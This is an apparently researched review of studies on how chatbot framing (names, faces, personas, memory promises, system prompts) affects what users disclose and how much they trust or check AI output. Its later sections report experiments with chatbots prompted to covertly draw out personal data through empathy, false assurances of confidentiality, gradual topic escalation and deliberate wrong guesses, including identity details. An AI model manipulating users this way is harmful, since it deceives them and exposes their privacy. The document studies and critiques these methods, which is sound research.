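# How Interface Design Changes What People Tell AI Systems and What They Hand Over to Them

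## What interface framing is and why it might change behaviour

Interface framing is the way an AI system is presented to its user: its name, described role and tone, whether it uses voice or text, its default settings, its button labels and the steps needed to complete an action. A company can change all of these without changing the underlying AI model. Researchers have studied the effects of such choices since the early 1990s, when the machine was a desktop computer. Today it is more often a chatbot that people consult about their health and money, or an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending email or editing files for its user. Interface framing also matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend and in their interests, because an interface can lead people to tell even a well-trained model too much or to stop checking what it produces.

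### One model in two products

Suppose a company builds two products on the same language model. The first is a companion called Maya, with a face and a warm voice. It greets the user by name and brings up the argument with a sister that the user described last week. The second is an empty, unnamed text box. It starts afresh each session, and a line of grey type above it warns that employees may read conversations. Both products draw on the same medical knowledge when a user asks about a rash.

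Maya is a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. Its name, face and voice are anthropomorphic cues, which are features that suggest a human being, and so is a sentence beginning "I feel". The text box has almost none of these cues.

The two might differ in disclosure, which is the personal information a user gives an AI system, whether or not the system asked for it. Someone who tells Maya about a miscarriage discloses something, and so does someone who pastes a payslip into the text box to ask about a tax code. Delegation means letting the system decide or act in the user's place. Reliance means acting on the system's output, or accepting it as one's own answer, while still taking the last step oneself. A user who copies down a dose that Maya suggests is relying on the system, while one who lets Maya order the tablets is delegating. Reliance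 is often sensible, but it becomes overreliance when the user accepts output that is wrong.

Friction is any step, delay or question that makes an action take more effort or thought. The grey line above the text box hardly counts, because nobody has to stop for it. A box that users must tick before their first message would count, as does a permission prompt, where the user must allow or refuse an action before an agent takes it. Such friction can become less effective through habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a message as they see it repeatedly.

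### Three layers, and where a persona belongs

Both products have three layers. The bottom layer is the trained model, which is the same in Maya and in the text box. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. The middle layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it. Maya's might tell the model to be affectionate and to end each reply with a question. The top layer is the visible surface, which includes labels, buttons, defaults and the voice. An experiment that only compared Maya with the text box would change the upper two layers together, so researchers could not tell which of them had caused a difference in disclosure.

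A persona, the character that a system presents (an expert, a friend, a tool), does not fit neatly into this scheme. Like redesigning a button, writing a persona takes little effort, since a developer types a paragraph without changing the model's weights. But the paragraph changes the model's own replies, which is otherwise done through training. Training also determines how well a model can keep up a character.

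In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) used prompts, without retraining, to make three chatbots from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three talked with people about their career worries. One had no persona, and another could add short generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". The third spoke as an invented person who had once had the user's own problem, for instance a computer science graduate who had struggled to break into AI research. In the final sample of 170 people, rapport ratings were lowest for the chatbot with no persona, higher for the one with generic remarks and highest for the invented person. But people in the invented-person group had also picked their partner from five written profiles, a visible part of the interface, so the difference cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. The study also does not show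 whether greater rapport led people to disclose more, because the questionnaire did not measure disclosure. Oh and colleagues point out that the existing evidence that prompts can control a chatbot's character is strongest within a single session.

### Social habits

One explanation for why interface framing might change behaviour is that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they learned with other people. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued for this theory, called "Computers Are Social Actors". In its best-known experiment, students took lessons and a test from a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on that same machine, others on an identical machine in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, much as people go easier on a teacher who asks for feedback in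 person.

A small change in a computer's manner may be enough to change how people judge it. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a problem to solve with a computer that was either dominant (it used assertions and commands, showed high confidence and went first) or submissive (it asked, suggested, showed low confidence and went second). People recognised the difference, and they rated the computer as more competent when its manner matched their own personality. Both versions gave the same information, so this is an almost pure example of interface framing.

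The prediction for disclosure is that people will reveal more to a more humanlike system. People open up to those who have opened up to them, and they do so gradually. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that reciprocity and the order of the questions both affect whether people reveal intimate things to a computer. So if Maya shares something personal of its own and works up from small talk, people should tell it more than they tell the text box.

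A later study cast serious doubt on the theory. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, whereas the original comparison had ten per group. The average was 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once it is familiar. She acknowledges, though, that participants today may assume all computers share data through the cloud, and so may have been polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. A revised version of the theory, described in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, holds that users gradually form separate habits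 for dealing with machines.

The replication seems to weaken the claim that social responses are automatic and universal more than it weakens the prediction about Maya. Heyselaar followed the original script, so the computer had no voice or face and called itself "this computer". Maya has nearly everything that computer lacked, and it also has a memory. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) observes that the classic experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. They are therefore poor evidence either way about a system that can draw on months of conversations with its user.

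### The fear of being judged

An equally natural argument supports the opposite prediction. People keep embarrassing things to themselves because they worry about what the listener will think, and a machine has no opinion of them. On this view, every cue that makes a system seem more like a person should reduce disclosure, so people asked about drinking or debt should reveal more to the blank text box than to Maya.

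Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, separated two aspects of having a human listener. "Mere presence" is having another person in the room, and "mere belief" is thinking that another person, in the room or elsewhere, is observing and judging the answers. They held presence constant and varied belief by introducing the same on-screen interviewer as either automatic or controlled by a colleague in another room. People who thought it was automatic reported less fear of being judged badly, although the study did not count what they disclosed. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found no similar drop in inhibition when people imagined the same consultation with a chatbot instead of a doctor.

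People can also feel more at ease with one listener but say more to another. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one study in which people shared more with a human than with a robot, and another in which they felt less tense with the robot.

An interface can be humanlike in its warmth of manner or in leading users to believe that a person is listening. The two predictions conflict directly only if these always go together, and a designer can increase the warmth without creating the belief. Gratch and colleagues hoped to do this with their interviewer, which nodded, smiled and said it was sorry to hear that, with no person behind it. Maya works the same way as long as users know that it is software. In the interviews behind *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), people who used general chatbots for their mental health called the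 conversations both "personalized" and "nonjudgmental", and felt comfortable telling the chatbot the sort of thing they would tell a therapist. Both mechanisms seem to be at work in the same person. Because warmth and belief can vary separately, an experiment's result can support either prediction only if the researchers specify which one they changed.

### Weighing benefit against risk

Privacy calculus, the economist's explanation, is that people weigh what they could gain from sharing something against what might go wrong, and share when the gain looks larger. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender and Self-Disclosure* traces the idea to Laufer and Wolfe and the named theory to Culnan in 1999. The theory predicts that framing changes disclosure by changing how large the risk or the gain seems. The grey warning would make the risk more vivid, and Maya's memory would make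 sharing more rewarding.

With language models, the benefit itself depends on what the user discloses. A chatbot gives a better answer when users tell it their age, medication and symptoms than when they tell it only their symptoms. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that cautious users therefore get weaker results, and so may judge the tool by answers that their own caution made worse.

With companion chatbots, perceived and actual privacy risk can move in opposite directions. A companion has to store what users tell it in order to remember them, which exposes them more. Yet according to research reviewed in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, people worry less about privacy and are more willing to disclose when a chatbot seems more human. If that is right, social habits affect disclosure partly by distorting the perceived risk that people weigh in the privacy calculus.

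The theory's weakness is that it is compatible with nearly any result. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and 35% discussed their personal finances with it. One can say that the benefit must have outweighed the risk, but if they had kept quiet, one could just as easily have said the reverse. Neither explanation is worth much unless someone measures the benefit separately.

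### The norms of a setting

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that privacy means information flowing appropriately, and that the setting determines what is appropriate. Her later version of the theory, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), describes any flow of information by five things: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or with consent. Nobody minds when a tenant shows a landlord proof of income, but a friend who passes on details of someone's troubled marriage has done wrong, even if no harm follows.

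The theory predicts that people will tell an interface whatever suits the setting it reminds them of. A chatbot with a white coat and "Dr" before its name evokes the norms of a clinic, where people describe their symptoms in full. Maya evokes the norms of friendship. In both cases a technology company receives the information, so framing can change where the information seems to go without changing where it actually goes.

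Tran and colleagues tested Nissenbaum's theory and found only moderate support for it. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations went to somebody else, and rated how appropriate each one was. The ratings depended on whether the user had consented, whether the data were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. The recipient (a hospital or a big technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. Even the largest effect was modest. Collecting the data without telling people, rather than asking them first, lowered the rating by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. These results are awkward for Nissenbaum, who set her theory against "notice and choice", the approach under which any practice is acceptable if users were told about it and could refuse.

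Another answer in the same survey supports her view better. Respondents were fairly willing to give a chatbot their chat history in exchange for more personal responses (63 out of 100) but very unwilling to give it their email (17), even though they rated chats as more sensitive. Her view can explain this because email belongs to a different setting. The privacy calculus can also explain it, however, because the company already holds the chat history. All of these answers are opinions about what should happen to data after people share it, so they don't show whether the white coat would lead anyone to report more symptoms.

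### Whether checking seems worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people check a machine's work when the effort of checking looks small beside what is at stake, and that overreliance, or accepting wrong answers, does not come from a fixed mental bias. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer reduced overreliance only in hard mazes, because following the explanation there was far less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to read and when a correct answer paid more.

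An interface can make checking an answer easier, for example by putting a link to the source beside each claim. It can also take away the effortless option by forcing a wait before the answer appears, though Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier work in which such steps made people accept fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

Tone matters because it changes how much error people expect. In the formal model of *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the less error workers expect, the less time they spend checking. The model predicts that inducing too much trust makes work faster but worse, while making outputs easier to verify reduces both missed errors and total time. The paper's tests used AI reviewers, so these remain predictions for people. People may already expect too little error, since *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which users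 overestimated what language models know. A system prompt that tells the AI to sound like a confident expert would raise that estimate further without making its answers more accurate. Spoken replies also make checking harder, because a listener cannot skim them again or click through to a source.

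## The same chatbot presented as a person, a machine or a stranger

Social habits should make people tell a chatbot more if it seems human, but fear of judgement should make them tell it less. Researchers can test which effect is stronger by keeping a chatbot's questions the same and changing its name, picture or description of itself. Such experiments have found both increases and decreases in what people tell the chatbot when it seems more human.

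### Sam and Chatbot D12

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the simplest versions of this experiment, which Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues ran. They had 22 English-speaking adults talk to two chatbots in random order. Both chatbots followed the same script, but the researchers introduced one as a human research assistant named Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". The questions, which covered physical health, work, social life and personal goals, were personal but not especially embarrassing.

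People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more. They also found Sam more comforting and thought it more capable of acting and feeling. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and an automatic analysis found stronger emotions, both positive and negative, in their answers to it. Which chatbot drew more disclosure therefore depends on whether disclosure is measured by length or by emotion.

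Neither trust nor ratings of the interaction as a whole differed significantly between the two. It is a little surprising that people talked more without reporting more trust, since a common explanation is that human cues make people talk by making them trust the system. But an experiment with 22 people could easily miss a modest difference, so this is weak evidence that the label leaves trust unchanged.

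Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction changed their behaviour whether or not they believed it. If so, Sam may have influenced people somewhat as a person would, without much of what Gratch and colleagues called "mere belief", the thought that somebody is listening and judging. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment, because everyone met both chatbots and the contrast between the labels was hard to miss, and written more to the "human" to be helpful. Dolan mentions this possibility, along with the novelty of the task. The conversations were also short, and Laban says that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude".

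In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of contrast by showing each participant only one label. The 334 participants, all students in Germany, answered eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answer after each one. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google language model writing as invented students. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who or what had written the answers. They had collected the partners' answers beforehand and added short waits to make the exchange feel live.

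Participants wrote an average of 198 words to a partner labelled human and 182 to one labelled AI, a difference of about 9%. The label accounted for less than 2% of the variation in length. Kleinert and colleagues also counted words about the self, emotions and social life as a share of everything each person wrote. This index was about 34 in both groups. The human label therefore led people to write more, but what they wrote was no more personal word for word. Kleinert and colleagues think that people are less motivated to engage with an AI, in which case word counts measure effort as well as openness.

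Some laws now require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI. People who were told their conversation partner was an AI still felt closer to it as they talked, as did those given the other label, but they ended up feeling less close (3.7 against 4.2 on a nine-step scale).

### A name on its own

Giving a chatbot a human name may have little effect on what people will tell it unless they are also told that it is human. Liu, Xu and Yao (2023), in *Can you tell me about yourself?*, showed 299 people a sample conversation with a chatbot named "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot". They then asked how willing people would be to give it 20 kinds of personal information, such as their age, address and mental state. Willingness averaged 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the name made no detectable difference.

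The name was probably too weak a cue. Another 82 people failed an attention check that asked them to recall it, and the remaining participants did not rate Sam as more humanlike than the others. Warren-Smith and Laban's Sam was a much stronger cue, because they said Sam was a person and every participant could compare Sam with D12.

The chatbot's described purpose did affect people's answers. They were more willing to share with a chatbot for professional health advice (6.5) than with one for companionship and social support (5.9), although the dialogue was identical. Nissenbaum's theory would predict this, since people expect to give personal details to a health adviser. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation, and participants read somebody else's conversation and then imagined what they would share. The result is evidence about first impressions of a product like Maya,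 and people may behave differently after weeks of use.

### A companion that remembers and a stranger that forgets

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested the companion role in actual conversations. They had 127 people in the United States talk to one of two chatbots twice, about a day apart. The "Familiar" chatbot called itself a friendly companion that would remember the user, and in the second session the first conversation appeared above the new one. The "Stranger" chatbot said that it did not know the user and would not remember what they shared, and that this would help it stay free of judgement.

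Both chatbots asked the same questions, and GPT-4o wrote short acknowledgements of the answers. Each participant had a factual session, with questions about books, sport, music and cooking, and an emotional session, with questions about loneliness, forming close relationships and painful losses. Half the participants had the factual session first.

When the emotional questions came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the Stranger chatbot (5.9 on a seven-point scale) than to the Familiar one (5.2). When the factual questions came first, people's comfort in the later emotional session did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, but they enjoyed that session more with the Familiar one (5.7 against 4.8) and were more eager to continue with it.

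Cox and colleagues use social penetration theory to explain why order matters. The theory holds that relationships move from superficial topics to intimate ones as trust grows. A chatbot that promises a lasting relationship and immediately asks about painful losses skips the early stages. Because it remembers what people say, they also find it harder to leave behind an answer they regret. A first conversation about books and recipes lets people get used to the chatbot at little risk. People need no such preparation with the Stranger because it offers no relationship to develop, much as they sometimes confide in a stranger on a train. One participant said the Stranger "wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another thought the Familiar chatbot was "getting friendly but it's just harvesting some info".

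The design cannot separate the effect of factual topics from the effect of practice. Everyone who had the emotional questions second had already used the chatbot once, and comfort rose somewhat between sessions overall. A group with two emotional sessions would have helped to separate the two effects. The statistical evidence is also modest, because Cox and colleagues compared several outcomes across several conditions and the p-values for these differences were between about 0.016 and 0.036.

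It is even less clear that people disclosed more to the Stranger. Emotional answers to the Stranger averaged 86 words, against 73 for the Familiar chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. People rated their own honesty similarly with both. The researchers chose to study how people felt about disclosing and did not inspect what they wrote. Conversations typically lasted about three minutes, so two sessions are weak evidence about a companion that someone uses for months.

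The Stranger's promise to forget was also untrue in one respect, because the researchers logged messages from both groups to fix technical problems and count words. The framing lowered the risk people perceived but did not change whether their messages were recorded.

These results are compatible with the longer answers to Sam. The researchers introduced Sam as a human research assistant, and participants had no particular reason to expect to meet Sam again. Seeming human and promising a lasting relationship are separate cues, and a designer can use either one alone.

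### Faces, robots and voices

Studies of a chatbot's appearance conflict more directly. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) expected people to disclose less to a chatbot with a very human face. They randomly assigned 178 adults, most of them 35 or younger, to a text chatbot with a stylised photo of a woman, a picture of a robot, or no face or figure. All three versions used the same wording.

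The result went against their prediction. When the chatbot asked about their greatest fear, people who saw the woman wrote more than either other group, and their answers scored higher for depth. The differences in depth were small to moderate (correlations of 0.28 against the robot and 0.21 against the version with no face or figure). The groups did not differ on three other open questions, which asked what people liked doing with friends or family, what they disliked most about their looks, and why they loved a particular person.

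The depth score averaged twelve features of an answer, including shame, admissions of failure, concrete details and positive emotions. A longer answer has more room for details, so length and depth are not independent measures. The average could also hide a fall in shame if other features rose.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on conversational interfaces, cites two contrary findings. Pickard and colleagues found that people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an embodied agent or a human interviewer. Wang and colleagues found that people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites another comparison, in which people chose similar topics with a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent,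 though they may not have revealed the same amount about those topics to each.

Stock and colleagues suggest that their setting explains the disagreement. Many earlier experiments used supervised spoken conversations, whereas their participants typed in private. The photo they used was also still, which may have avoided the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. These suggestions are reasonable, but the experiment did not vary any of these conditions. Supervised interviews also don't show how voice affects disclosure in everyday use.

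The match between a chatbot's appearance and its manner might matter too. Chen, Li and Ham (2024) varied the two separately in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*. A humanlike conversational style increased people's reported tendency to disclose, which was also higher when picture and style matched. In Stock and colleagues' experiment, the robot used the same language as the woman, so some people may have reacted more to the mismatch between its appearance and language than to the robot itself.

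### Sensitive questions and fear of judgement

The sensitivity of a question may partly explain when framing matters. The woman's photo affected answers about fear but not answers about pastimes, and people felt more comfortable with the Stranger only when the questions were emotional. But Sam received longer answers even to fairly mild questions. Sensitivity also doesn't explain the direction of the effects. Fear and shame are both sensitive topics, but a human face went with more disclosure in one study and less in the other.

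Fear of judgement explains this better. A face could encourage people to admit fears, because doing so often invites sympathy, and discourage them from admitting something shameful, because that risks condemnation. People who talked to the Stranger gave similar reasons for their comfort, saying they felt anonymous and less judged.

Stock and colleagues also found that people who saw the woman reported giving up their seat to a stranger more often than those whose chatbot had no face or figure. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar habits, so the photo, which also drew fuller answers about fear, may have led people to describe themselves more favourably. This is only one item, though, and the researchers reported no such difference for a similar question about giving money to homeless people.

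The result for the question about what people disliked about their looks is harder to explain. That question is closer to shame than the one about fear, so people should have told the woman less, but they did not. Averaging the depth scores may have hidden a difference, though this is a guess.

Kleinert and colleagues' idea about motivation can explain why people wrote more to partners labelled human, which fear of judgement alone cannot. People may make more effort for a person while still withholding whatever would embarrass them. They would then write more to a partner labelled human but admit more shameful things to one labelled a machine. This seems the best way to reconcile the results, but it needs to be tested directly in an experiment that varies both the label and how shameful the questions are, and measures the length and content of the answers.

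### What people say they would share and what they share

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing what people intend to disclose with what they actually disclose. Earlier research found that humanlike design increases people's intention to disclose by raising trust and reducing privacy concerns. *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) varied how humanlike a chatbot's design was, observed what 222 people disclosed online, and found that actual disclosure works differently.

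Trust did not necessarily lead people to share more. That fits the experiment with Sam and D12, where disclosure differed but trust apparently did not. Humanlike design could make the chatbot feel socially closer but also unsettling (the uncanny valley effect), so these two effects may partly cancel out.

Privacy concerns reduced actual disclosure, but they had less effect when the information was highly sensitive. Perhaps people who share something serious want help enough to accept the risk. Or perhaps most people hold back sensitive information anyway, which leaves less room for privacy concerns to make a difference. The distinction matters a lot to designers because only the first explanation means that worried people are sharing their most sensitive information.

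The other studies' results line up only partly with whether they measured intention or behaviour. The experiments with Sam, with labelled partners and with the woman's photo recorded real answers, and all found some advantage for human cues. Liu and colleagues measured willingness and found no effect of a human name, while Wang and colleagues found greater willingness to disclose to an algorithm. However, Pickard and colleagues studied answers in interviews but found an advantage for the bodiless voice, and Chen and colleagues measured reported willingness but found that a humanlike style increased it.

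Liu and colleagues defend their measure by citing earlier work by Laban, in which people's impressions of how much they had disclosed often agreed with objective measures. People also wrote more to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more. But those impressions came after a conversation, when people knew roughly how much they had revealed, while someone looking at a screenshot has to predict how much they would reveal.

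## Chatbots instructed to draw out personal information

Someone who wants personal information from users can write a system prompt that tells the chatbot to ask for it, even if the chatbot has no human name or picture. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how well this works and which way of asking works best. Every participant saw the same plain chat page, so the experiment varied only the parts of the system that users cannot see.

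### Four sets of instructions

Zhan and colleagues built 12 chatbots by combining four system prompts with three models that anyone can download: a small and a large version of Llama 3, and a small Mistral model. They recruited 502 paid participants through the research website Prolific and randomly assigned each to one chatbot. Participants could talk about anything they liked. Beforehand, they knew only that the study concerned their experience with the chatbot. They learned the study's real purpose afterwards and could then withdraw their data.

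The ordinary chatbot had only a default instruction to chat with the user. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn. The benefit-first chatbot first responded to the user's request, for instance by suggesting books, and then asked for personal information. The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also showed empathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, avoided judgement and assured users of confidentiality.

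To count what people revealed, the researchers used a language model built to extract facts from text to search the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results mostly matched the model's.

| Chatbot | Personal information drawn out | How it seemed to users | Users caught giving false details (40 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
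| Ordinary | Almost none in most conversations | Low risk, trusted | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-first | Riskier, and less trusted than ordinary or reciprocal | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | Riskier, and less trusted than ordinary | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct or benefit-first, more than ordinary | Least risky of the three that pried, trusted as much as ordinary | 4 |

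Zhan and colleagues had expected the benefit-first chatbot to collect the most personal information, but it collected no more than the direct one. The two may have been too similar in practice, since in about 54% of cases the direct chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for personal information, although it had not been told to.

People disclosed much the same kinds of information to each chatbot. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned health conditions and income less often, either because they were careful or because the chatbots asked about them less. A hobby and an illness each count as one item, so the number of items disclosed is a poor guide to how much harm a disclosure could do.

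### What asking does and what warmth does

Comparing the three chatbots instructed to draw out personal information with the ordinary one mainly shows that people reveal more when asked, which is unsurprising. The ordinary chatbot rarely requested personal details, while the other three all requested them at about the same rate.

Comparing the reciprocal chatbot with the benefit-first one is a better test of warmth, because the reciprocal chatbot's instructions differed mostly in their added warmth. People gave the reciprocal chatbot fewer details. It may have stayed longer with one problem instead of moving on to new facts, though the researchers did not test this.

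Warmth did change how the questions felt. People thought the direct and benefit-first chatbots asked for too much, and found their questions less relevant and less justified. They expressed discomfort in about 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-first one. One person who had talked to the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, and its users found its questions about as relevant and justified as those of a chatbot that was not trying to collect personal information.

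People also seem to have lied to it less. Zhan and colleagues took 70 participants who said they had given false information and 70 who said they had not, and checked what these people told the chatbot against their Prolific records. They could check only people who had mentioned something in those records, such as their age or country. Among those they could check, 40 of the 41 who said they had lied had given false details, as had 3 of the 20 who said they had not. Most of the 40 had talked to the direct or benefit-first chatbot.

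The reciprocal chatbot is the most worrying of the three, even though it collected less data, because people who feel looked after rather than interrogated have little reason to refuse, make something up, leave or warn anybody else. Zhan and colleagues describe the result as "less but more truthful data".

It is still unclear which chatbot obtained the most *true* information, because the researchers did not subtract false answers from their totals. The 40 confirmed cases don't settle the question either, because they come from a small group whose answers could be checked, and because people who told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing had few chances to lie to it.

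### "Up to 12.5 times"

Publicity for the experiment blurred the difference between collecting a lot of information and raising little suspicion. Desmarais (2025) reported in *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information* that the empathetic chatbots extracted the most information, the reverse of what Zhan and colleagues found. King's College London, in *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), called the reciprocal strategy the "most effective", as the researchers themselves do, but this is defensible only if being effective includes raising little suspicion.

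The university also announced that malicious chatbots could get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. It did not explain what it was comparing, and the figure does not appear in the text of the paper. It was probably comparing the ordinary chatbot with whichever prying chatbot collected the most. If so, the ratio is large partly because the ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing. Going from an average of half an item to six items, for example, would be a twelvefold increase. The figure therefore doesn't show that a malicious chatbot learns 12.5 times as much as people tell ChatGPT in everyday use.

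In a second, more informative comparison, Zhan and colleagues offered 50 other people an optional form before a promised chat, telling them that personal details would make the chat more personalised. Only 12 people gave any. In the main experiment, 39 of the 40 people who used the benefit-first chatbot on the large Llama model gave some personal information, as did 40 of the 43 who used the reciprocal one.

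The chatbots also drew out fuller answers than the form did. One person who wanted honeymoon advice told the reciprocal chatbot how old the couple were when they met and that their mother opposed the marriage. The form's open question produced answers like "I like country music", and all three people who completed every field of the form gave false information.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the chatbots' advantage. The form stated plainly that everything was optional, and the people filling it in had not yet received any help. People talking to a chatbot have to explain their situation to get useful advice, and the researchers counted those details too. But a malicious chatbot would benefit from this, since it asks its questions during a conversation in which the user already expects to explain things.

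### The history of reciprocity

The idea behind the reciprocal chatbot is much older than language models. In a 2000 experiment, Moon found that people told a computer more about themselves after it had disclosed something about itself. Lee, Yamashita and colleagues found the same with a chatbot in *"I hear you, I feel you"* (2020). Oh and colleagues, who summarise both findings, add that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

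*Dialoging Resonance* (2021) describes an experiment in which people discussing sensitive topics shared deeper thoughts and feelings with a chatbot that shared deeper ones itself than with a chatbot that shared little. It also cites research on online forums in which people reciprocated information, thoughts and feelings, with feelings reciprocated most strongly.

Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot tests this idea imperfectly, because it told stories about other people rather than itself and combined them with empathy and a promise of confidentiality. A minority of participants found the shared experiences artificial, but nobody complained about the supportive manner, so the support may have done more than the stories to put people at ease.

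People can also feel less open with a machine that often talks about itself. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside an industrial robot arm that made small talk. For half of them, the robot drew on invented experiences and disclosed something about itself in about 46% of its remarks. For the other half, it disclosed something in about 17%. People who worked with the more reserved robot rated their own disclosure almost a full point higher on a seven-point scale and felt that they and the robot worked together better. The two groups said about the same number of words.

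One explanation is that a robot arm built for factory work has no plausible private life to talk about. That would fit Oh and colleagues' point about appropriateness, and it suggests that reciprocity is less automatic than the early experiments implied. The study was small, though, and working with a physical robot on a shared task is very different from talking to a chatbot on a phone.

*AI with Friends?* (Jeong and Jung, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with several thousand users of a South Korean platform for chatting with AI characters. The characters' messages mentioned "my acquaintance", "my friend" or "my close friend". In the preliminary results, these mentions increased engagement, mainly because users who replied went on to interact more. Mentioning a close friend did not consistently increase engagement more than mentioning a less close one, and the effect did not depend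 systematically on how deep the user's relationship with the character already was.

Jeong and Jung measured engagement, not disclosure. A longer conversation gives people more opportunities to reveal something, but users may have spent the extra time asking about the character's imaginary friend. The experiment shows that a company can test this kind of cue on thousands of customers at once and see in its own data which wording keeps them talking.

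### A chatbot that adapts to the user

The chatbot in *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) changed its approach during the conversation to obtain a particular kind of information, whereas the reciprocal chatbot used the same approach with everyone. After each message, a language model estimated how willing the user was to share private information and how precisely they shared it. The system then chose one of four approaches, such as moving gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one, or making a wrong guess that the user would want to correct. It also worded its replies to make the prying harder to notice.

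The 84 participants were mostly Chinese university students, and each had nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. The adaptive chatbot obtained the kind of information it sought in 73% of conversations. Choosing among the four approaches at random succeeded in 57%, and keeping to a single approach succeeded in 46% to 63%.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is a 205% increase, from 20.2% of conversations without any of the four approaches to 61.7% with them. Elsewhere they give the baseline as 32.7% and don't reconcile the two figures. The adaptive chatbot's success rate was a little more than twice 32.7%. The baseline chatbot was also trying to extract information covertly, so neither baseline figure describes an ordinary chatbot.

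The most worrying result is that chatbots instructed to seek details that help prove someone's identity obtained some in about 44% of conversations, while chatbots with no particular target obtained none. One student who wanted help revising for exams gave the chatbot a phone number because it offered to send personalised reminders. A worker refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it. That is only one case, but a fixed rule may protect people better than judging each request by how helpful the chatbot seems.

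Participants mostly did not notice the manipulation. One thought the chatbot asked questions to help better, and another found it hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. When the adaptive chatbot had no specific target, people trusted it more than the baseline and were more satisfied with it. When it had a specific target, their trust and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline.

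The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues divided 84 people among seven kinds of chatbot, each with and without a target, which leaves about six people per combination if the groups were equal. They did not check whether the answers were true. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but Zhan and colleagues' experiment shows why such claims need checking.

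### How far these results apply

People on Prolific are used to answering questions for money. Zhan and colleagues accepted only those who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, so their participants may have been unusually cooperative. They may also have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the researchers. But many of them lied to it about details that Prolific already held, so they clearly did not treat it as just another part of the survey. Each person had only one conversation, so the study does not show whether the reciprocal chatbot's advantage would grow as people came to trust it or fade as they began to wonder about its questions.

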